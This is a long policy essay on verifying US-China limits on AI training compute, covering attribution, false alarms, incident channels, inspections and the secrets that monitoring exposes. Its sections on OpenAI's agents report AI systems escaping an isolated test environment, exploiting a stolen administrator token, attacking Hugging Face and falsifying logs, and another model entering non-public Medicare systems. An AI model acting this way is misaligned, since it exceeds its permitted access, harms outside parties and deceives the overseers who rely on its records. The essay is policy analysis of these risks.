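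Even if investigators identify the developer, its government may not have known about the training run. Private companies build the leading American models, and one might break a cap to get ahead of a domestic competitor. Beijing might doubt that a company could do this without Washington's knowledge, and Washington would probably be even more doubtful if the company were Chinese.

A developer could also exceed a cap by mistake. An engineer might miscount the training data, or a company might believe that post-training did not count towards the limit. The size of the excess is a clue to intent. A run 10% over the cap could easily be a mistake, but a developer could hardly explain a run at 100 times the cap as a counting error. Secrecy also suggests intent, although a company that hides a site may be deceiving its own government as well as the inspectors.

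A treaty could make it less important to know who ordered a prohibited training run. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what both their agencies and their companies do in space. A compute treaty with the same rule would oblige a government to stop a prohibited run on its territory, whether or not the government had ordered it. The government's reaction would then be evidence of its intentions, because a government that had known nothing about the run would have little reason to protect it. This evidence would be imperfect, since a government caught cheating could shut down the run and keep a copy of the model.

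### When a permitted training run fails

If a complying state's data centre loses power or one of its permitted training runs fails, the state may have to decide whether the cause was a fault or an attack. It would be especially likely to suspect an attack if its rival had threatened to enforce the limit by sabotage.

Faults are so common in large training runs that a single failure is almost no evidence of an attack. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A saboteur could hide a few extra failures among so many, and an engineer who expected sabotage could find a suspicious failure every day.

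OpenAI's own AI agents caused an outage at the company on 4 July 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In late June, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used an administrator's token to install code that let them run commands. Their activity later overloaded the system. In a military crisis, engineers who found a stolen token and unauthorised code on a failed server might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service first.

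### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely the government thought cheating was beforehand. In an invented example, a monitor catches 80 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of innocent cases, and the government initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival is cheating. Out of 1,000 such cases, 20 are violations, and the monitor catches 16 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms in the 980 innocent cases. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 25 percent chance of cheating.

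In a crisis, the government might think before the alarm that there was a 20 percent chance of cheating. In 1,000 such cases, the monitor would catch 160 of the 200 violations and raise 40 false alarms, so the same alarm would mean an 80 percent chance of cheating.

| Chance that the rival is cheating | In calm times | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 2% | 20% |
| After one alarm | 25% | 80% |
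| After an alarm and a clear second check | 6% | 46% |
| After two alarms | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows assume a second check that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of it. If that check found no cheating, it would settle the matter for most purposes in calm times, but in a crisis it would leave the government about equally inclined to believe and disbelieve its rival. If both checks relied on the same power readings, the second would add very little, because a cryptocurrency mine that caused a false alarm in one could also cause it in the other.

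In the earlier illustration, acting first made sense if the chance of a breakout was above 89 percent with timely warning, or above 33 percent without it. An alarm in calm times would leave the government's estimate of that chance below both thresholds, but the same alarm in a crisis would push it well above the lower one, even though nothing at the suspected site had changed.

The illustration probably overstates how strongly an alarm indicates cheating in a crisis, because it assumes that monitoring stays as accurate as before. Armed forces use more computing when they expect to fight, and companies may move work between data centres to protect it, so innocent activity looks more unusual. If the false alarm rate rose from 5 to 10 percent, an alarm during the crisis would indicate a 67 percent chance of cheating. Analysts would have to notice the change and persuade frightened leaders to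 allow for it.

An accused government that knows it is innocent may see the accusation as the accuser's pretext for breaking the agreement or attacking. It then has reason to prepare for the worst, and its preparations could set off more alarms.

An innocent country is likely to set off an alarm eventually. If the monitor reported every three months, the country would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in two years.

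### What false alarms do to deterrence

A second illustration uses the payoffs from Gan's game, in which complying is worth 2.5, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. Assume that any alarm ends the agreement and starts a race. If an honest country sets off a false alarm with probability *q*, complying is worth 2.5 − 1.5*q* on average. If a breakout sets off an alarm with probability *d*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d*. Cheating is no better than complying if

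*d* ≥ (0.7 + 1.5*q*) / 2.2

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm needed after a breakout | Worth of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 2.50 |
| 5% | 35% | 2.43 |
| 10% | 39% | 2.35 |
| 20% | 45% | 2.20 |

False alarms weaken deterrence because a country that may lose the agreement even if it complies gives up less by cheating. If inspectors make the monitor more sensitive and this causes more false alarms, the chance of detection must rise by at least 0.68 percentage points for each percentage point added to the false alarm rate, or the monitor will deter less.

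The monitor in the first illustration would still deter cheating easily, because it catches 80 percent of violations and needs to catch only 35 percent. Its false alarm rate could rise to 70 percent before cheating became the better choice, but at that rate complying would be worth only 1.45, and the agreement would usually collapse even if nobody had cheated. If either country's false alarms could end the agreement, a 20 percent chance of a false alarm for each would reduce the value of complying to 1.96. For a reasonably good monitor, false alarms threaten the agreement's survival more than they threaten deterrence.

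Checking alarms before acting on them would prevent most of this damage. Suppose inspectors follow up every alarm, confirming 90 percent of real breakouts and clearing 90 percent of honest countries. With a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, the monitor would need to catch 37 percent of breakouts instead of 45, and complying would be worth 2.47 instead of 2.2. The calculation leaves out the time inspections take, which may be the main objection to inspecting in a crisis.

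### How long it took to identify OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face is the best recent evidence of how long attribution can take when AI systems act without orders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed it had isolated from the internet. It had switched off some of their safeguards to see what they could do. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

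| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents have reached the internet, and an internal team notices |
| 4 July | The agents cause the Artifactory outage |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

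OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the attack and of the company's finding, and Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) gives the dates of the two announcements. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion quickly but could only guess who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a frontier AI company because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He was right, but companies in both the United States and China would have fitted that description.

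OpenAI learned partly by luck that it was responsible for the attack. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. According to Willison, Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Neither company could have solved the case as quickly alone, because Hugging Face had only the evidence from the victim's side and OpenAI had the evidence from the attacker's.

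OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and about a week from its end, to identify its own agents, even though it had full access to its own records and a cooperative victim. Rival governments would have neither advantage, and nine days would use up almost half of a three-week response time. Because the agents had falsified logs, even honest investigators could not rely on the records without checking them.

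Establishing intent took longer. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Delangue accepted within about a day that the company had no malicious intent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August 2026, more than six weeks after the attack. It too concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

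A hostile government might not have accepted this explanation. OpenAI had asked the models to attempt advanced attacks, so a suspicious investigator could have seen a weapons test and taken "the software did it on its own" for a cover story. The company had also known since late May that its agents were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A rival that learned of these six weeks of warning would have had to decide whether the company had been careless or had wanted the agents to succeed.

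It is less clear when governments learned of the attack. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission, the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). A foreign government might therefore have first learned of the attack from OpenAI's announcement.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual patients' records were accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). VOA reports that Australia disclosed the breach later. Neither account gives dates for the discovery, the attribution or the notice to the Australian government, so the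 case is weak evidence about delay.

Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an attack. If the Medicare portal and Hugging Face had both been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have found two accidents in two months hard to believe. But two accidents are less of a coincidence if the same company is training both models in the same way.

An accident can also cast suspicion on the wrong country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a case in which Kimi, a Chinese AI model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). A Chinese investigator who saw only that the data was going to an American company could reasonably have suspected American espionage.

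### A nuclear false alarm in 1979

A test also caused a nuclear false alarm on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, reported in 1981 that simulated attack data had entered the live warning system by mistake. Within minutes, officers had checked the warning against direct satellite and radar readings and found no missiles, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

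The officers had sensors that did not depend on the faulty data, and real missiles would have landed within about half an hour. An alarm about a secret training run might leave weeks to check it, which makes an immediate mistaken attack less likely. However, no event like missiles landing, or failing to land, would show whether the alarm was true. An accused state could show an empty building, and its rival could still suspect that the run had finished or moved elsewhere.

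NORAD later built a separate facility for testing, and inspectors of a compute limit would need to take similar care. They could measure a monitor's real error rates by staging violations and counting how many it caught. Without such tests, nobody would know whether the rates were close to the 80 and 5 percent in the illustration. But both governments would have to know which violations were staged, or a test could set off the crisis the monitor was meant to prevent.

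### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to warn each other about AI accidents. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which made it easier to discuss while the two sides were in a dispute over chips.

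The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel after the Washington summit later that week. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes, are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing uses "AI". Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

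#### What the channel might cover

Brown reports that Bessent told Axios his talks with Chinese officials had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups' use of AI for cyber or biological threats. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

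None of these descriptions includes a prohibited training run, because the two countries have not agreed to prohibit any. Under a future limit, a government could still use the channel to report that one of its companies had broken a cap, or to ask whether its rival knew anything about an outage.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that the two countries expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the channel and no details of how officials would handle alerts. It adds that on the eve of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify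 who would staff the channel, the threshold for an alert or what should happen after one.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

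The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule might stop an AI system from responding to an alarm by itself, but it would not help people decide whether the alarm was real.

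#### What experts doubt

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical fault for an attack. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, similarly argues that the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has agreed on what an AI incident is.

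The hotline's history is more encouraging than this comparison suggests, because leaders used it for events that no definition had covered. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the *Liberty*, a damaged American ship, were only going to investigate. The two countries did not agree on detailed rules for reporting nuclear accidents until 1971, eight years after they set up the line. So the lack of a definition two months after the September summit is not a sign of failure.

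The 1971 agreement would also be a useful model for AI. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. An AI version could require a government to report an event before it knew the cause. OpenAI's case suggests that if the government waited for full attribution, the notice might come too late.

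Officials cannot report what companies have not told them. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry on 11 July, Washington could not have identified them as OpenAI's before 20 July unless the company had worked faster. But Beijing could have sent details of the stolen credentials and asked American companies to search for them. Such exchanges may be more useful than admissions of responsibility.

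A claim of accident sent through the channel is easy to fake, since a cheating government would say the same about its breakout. A government is more believable if it reports the event before its rival discovers it and includes details that the rival can check. It may be reluctant to share those details, because they could reveal weaknesses in its companies' security or show how it detects intrusions. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Chan warned that distrust between the governments could hinder even limited technical exchanges, EconoTimes reports.

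A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military agreement may matter as much as the AI channel, because a misread AI incident would become most dangerous once commanders began to respond to it.

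### Inspections, panels and agreed responses

#### Challenge inspections

A suspicious government could demand an inspection at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The inspected state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. In those four and a half days, a developer could delete a model and its records, but it would struggle to remove 3,200 chips and their cooling equipment unnoticed. The inspectors might therefore prove that an undeclared data centre existed without proving what anyone had trained there.

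No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that a wrong accusation will embarrass them or invite one in return. A demand for access can also make a crisis worse. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded special inspections of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its response was useful evidence of its intentions, even without an inspection.

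A compute agreement could make inspections less provocative by requiring each side to carry out a small number every year. An inspection would then not amount to an accusation, and inspectors could visit a suspicious site without saying why. Both sides would still have to accept losing some secrets.

#### Joint technical panels

A standing panel of experts from both countries could examine the evidence in private. The United States and the Soviet Union created the similar Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first limits on strategic weapons. In 1973, the United States asked about new silos at Soviet missile fields, which it feared might hold extra missiles. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts, and by 1977 the United States had concluded this was true. The commission helped keep a false alarm from ending the agreement.

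Four years would be far too slow for a compute limit, since even the longest response window in Gan's main example is 12 months. A panel also cannot force a state that cheats to confess. In 1983, the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated a treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

A panel would be most useful for facts that both sides can test, such as whether a computer's records match its power use. Its members could agree on the evidence even if they disagreed about intent. Before a crisis, they could also agree on how likely each type of sensor is to give a false alarm. Leaders would find it harder to exaggerate an alarm in a crisis if their own experts had already approved those figures.

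#### Graduated responses

In the deterrence illustration, any alarm ended the agreement. Governments could instead agree on steps that become more serious as the evidence grows stronger. The example timetable below is designed to fit within three weeks.

| Days after the alarm | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The accuser shares the alarm privately and asks for an explanation |
| 2 | The accused state halts the disputed work and preserves the records |
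| 3–7 | Inspectors visit the site |
| 8–14 | A joint panel reports which facts it accepts and which it disputes |
| 15 onwards | If the dispute continues, the accuser may train a model with as much compute as the alleged violation used |

The final step would let the accuser partly catch up without abandoning the whole agreement. Because the accused state would know in advance what the accuser could do, it would be less likely to mistake the response for a breakout. Both sides would then lose much less from a false alarm than the 1.5 points in the illustration.

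A government that wanted to escape the limit could invent an alarm and use the procedure as an excuse to train. Requiring some support from the panel would make this harder, but if the panel had equal numbers of experts from each country, those from the accused state could block a justified response. The two sides could ask a neutral member to break ties, if they could find one they both trusted with their AI secrets.

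A cheat could also use the procedure to gain time. At the start of Gan's pause, the delay might not matter much, because leaders facing the 90-day run described earlier would have about seven months to decide. After two years, they would have only three weeks, and a two-week investigation would leave them one week.

Halting the disputed work on the second day would help if the training run was still in progress. An innocent state would lose a few weeks' use of one data centre, but a cheating state would lose time it needed for its breakout, so the investigation would use up less of the time the accuser had to respond. The halt would not help if the cheating state had already finished the run or had started another at an undiscovered site.

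## What monitoring reveals to a rival

An inspector who visits a data centre to check an alarm also sees how the site gets its power, how engineers have linked the chips and which rooms are off limits. The visit may clear an innocent state, but it gives a rival information that could be useful in a war. A government may therefore turn inspectors away even if it has complied with the limits.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider what monitoring reveals to a rival the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is so rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival look wherever it liked. An explanation must also account for why states so often refuse to allow this.

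### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret, and its rival can tolerate this or respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. The two can also make a deal in which the first state does not arm and the rival rewards it. For a deal to work, the rival must have a good enough chance of detecting secret arming (the transparency requirement), but it must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal (the security requirement).

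If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the two states' combined savings from a deal, *G* is how much better off a cheating state is if it succeeds than if it faces punishment, and *k* is the cost of the effort.

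With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the rival needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the rival needs at least a 63 percent chance of detecting it. If any access that gave the rival more than a 50 percent chance of detection would make an attack too attractive, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. In Gan's pause, a breakout gets faster every month as compute grows, so inspectors would need more and more access from a state that was no more willing to give it.

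If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

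This is probably too optimistic for AI. In the model, one state can compensate the other with a larger share of whatever they are disputing, but it is hard to see what Beijing could offer Washington for giving up a lead that American leaders thought would be decisive. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the trade-off is an important obstacle but find that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. Monitoring that revealed no secrets would remove one reason to refuse a compute limit, but a state could still refuse because it valued AI too highly.

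### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

In the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

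Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because each took years to build and spies could easily see the work. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that if the "bareness of the cupboard" were exposed, France might doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

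In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. It later decided it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and American industrial processes. The treaty the two sides signed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. American officials knew this would let the Soviet Union hide some violations, but judged the arrangement good enough.

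Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but it does not show how many deals would have succeeded without the trade-off. The evidence is also better for the American side, because Soviet internal discussions are less accessible.

### What a compute inspector would learn

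Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so a government would lose little by declaring where they are. Inspectors would learn more from what satellites cannot see, such as which substation a site depends on, how long its backup power lasts and which customers use which halls. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, adds in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work.

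A government that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would help a rival identify them. If it declared 40 sites and closed three to inspectors, the rival would have a good idea which three to attack first. Records of unused chips would also show how much computing power the armed forces could take over in a week.

In calm times, a government may accept this in exchange for knowing what its rival is doing. In a crisis, the rival could use the same list of sites, power supplies and chip counts to choose targets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, warn that an adversary could use inspection data to plan attacks on civilian factories capable of military production, or to sabotage them in peacetime. Coe and Vaynman think a similar fear shaped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military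 bases, where they might have gathered targeting information.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that international inspectors had visited for years, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Intelligence agencies already knew where the plants were, so the attack is not evidence that inspections helped the attackers. Even so, a defence ministry asked to declare its data centres would remember the attack and worry that a rival could use the declaration to choose targets.

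Declaring a site might also help to protect it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, and have kept doing so through several military crises. Both countries have a reason to keep the agreement, because bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border. A compute treaty could include a similar promise, but it might be weaker because bombing a data centre would not carry that risk.

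### Between missile silos and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much that monitoring reveals. They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies.

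| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear facilities: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Wide use | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements. Biotechnology: a ban without inspections |

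Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not classify training clusters. Daley places clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a large cluster is big, stays in one place and is hard to hide. But the equipment inside has many uses, like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster's chips can switch from serving customers to analysing intelligence or training a prohibited model much faster than a shipyard can switch to building battleships.

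A compute cap makes it less important to tell military AI from civilian AI, since inspectors do not need to know what a model is for. But it does not make the two any less integrated, and a cloud data centre may hold the secrets of hundreds of companies and several government agencies.

Governments can change where a technology falls in the table. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had put its missiles in silos, while its space rockets still took off from large, well-known sites, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites became harder to control in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons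 failed.

The United States and China could try to make training clusters more like nuclear facilities by requiring developers to carry out large runs at dedicated sites that do no military work and serve no outside customers. Inspectors there would learn a lot about AI development but little about anything else. Companies would lose money whenever chips at those sites stood idle, and the armed forces would need their own data centres. For a long-lasting limit, dedicated sites may still be a better investment than more sophisticated sensors.

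Nuclear inspections also show that giving information to an adversary can make a state safer. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. AI companies have more to lose from espionage than reactor operators did, because their training methods may be their most valuable secret.

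Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in general. They suggest that states focus on limiting harmful behaviour, because others can observe its effects without looking inside AI systems. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. For a breakout, that would usually be too late.

### Better verification and better spying

Daley argues that it is only half true that better technology will let governments verify more while intruding less. He imagines an agreement milder than a cap, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them but remain free to carry them out. Both might accept this if they valued being warned more than being able to surprise the other. A country in the lead probably would not accept it if it expected a short lead to become permanent.

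Even very limited reports under such an agreement could reveal a good deal to a rival. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An AI system might combine the reports with data on power use, satellite images, hiring and chip deliveries to estimate when the next model would be ready. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better software, so a government would have to guess what today's data might reveal in five years.

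Daley fears that these problems will reinforce each other. A government worried about such inferences restricts its data, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which worries the government further. Domestic opponents of the agreement can make the dispute worse by treating any remaining uncertainty as proof that verification is inadequate.

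Daley's argument resembles Schelling's account of two nervous governments adjusting their warning systems. He does not show whether the process would stabilize or escalate with AI, but his argument suggests that a government offering better analysis in place of inspections should not expect its rival to welcome the offer.

#### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963 show how a dispute over access can become a dispute over the number of inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required some visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, including how the inspections would work. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical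 calculation, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept.

Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Seven is clearly better, but the arithmetic cannot establish whether either chance is high enough.

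The two sides never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where verifying a ban would have required inspections.

Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology and on whether anyone noticed the digging. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An opponent of a compute cap could likewise assume conditions that make it easy to hide training across many small data centres. Distributed training is a real weakness of a cap, but an opponent can always make it look more serious by assuming that the cheating state has better engineers and more luck.

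Daley wants experts from both countries to test such claims, with disclosed funding and independent replication, before governments commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, but it spent two decades developing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and AI negotiators could not wait that long. Even agreeing on who counts as an expert could be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* implies this when it warns that any US-China talks on AI safety are vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security.

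### Ways to reveal less

#### Limited hardware records

The missile sensor of 1987 worked because inspectors needed to answer only one question with it. Daley wants compute monitoring to follow the same principle, which he calls filterability. The equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on.

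The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* partly limits what a rival learns by passing on only fingerprints of a data centre's traffic. But inspectors would still need to check some of the work behind the fingerprints, which could reveal more.

Reporting less often would also reveal less to a rival. A device that only confirmed compliance, and did so once a month, would reveal almost nothing about a laboratory's schedule. But a violation could then go undetected for a month, longer than the three weeks leaders might have to respond late in Gan's pause.

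Nobody has shown that filtering would work against a determined state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this would work across a whole agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that governments could misuse verification mechanisms and that research on them could help evaders, though it says its own contribution to either risk is probably small.

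#### Managed access

Inspectors could also accept restrictions on what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. Covering equipment may not hinder a search for nerve gas, but logging off the computers in a data centre would hide most of the evidence.

Managed access would therefore work best for counting chips and checking the links between them. An inspector could choose racks at random, open them and trace the cables without reading a screen. Checking what the chips had computed would require far more access and risk a greater loss of secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without the physical obstacles that protect nuclear material. An inspector who copied the weights at the leader's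 data centre could help a follower more than a year of its own research would.

#### Third-party inspectors

In principle, a neutral inspector that reported only whether each state was complying would remove the trade-off. In practice, Coe and Vaynman find, a state may doubt that the inspector will report its rival's cheating, or may fear that the rival's spies have infiltrated the inspectors. Iraq had good reason for the second fear, since the CIA infiltrated United Nations inspection teams there.

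Neutral staff would be especially hard to find for AI monitoring, because many of the people who understand frontier training have worked for American or Chinese companies. An agency that held both countries' records would also be a target for every capable intelligence service. The agency would be safer if it analysed the data at each site, took away only its conclusions and let the inspected state search its staff as they left.

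None of these methods removes the trade-off, but the 1987 treaty shows that they do not have to. They need to give the inspecting state enough evidence to deter significant cheating, while revealing little enough that the inspected state will accept them. A cap that tolerated small violations would make this much easier.

### When the inspectors leave

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years without conditions, although some American experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The pandemic had already halted inspections in March 2020, but this caused little alarm because the reason was obvious and applied to both sides.

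In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases and then expecting to inspect them.

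Putin may mainly have wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine. But his complaint fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state may refuse inspections even if it has no new weapons to hide, because they would leave it exposed to attack by its rival.

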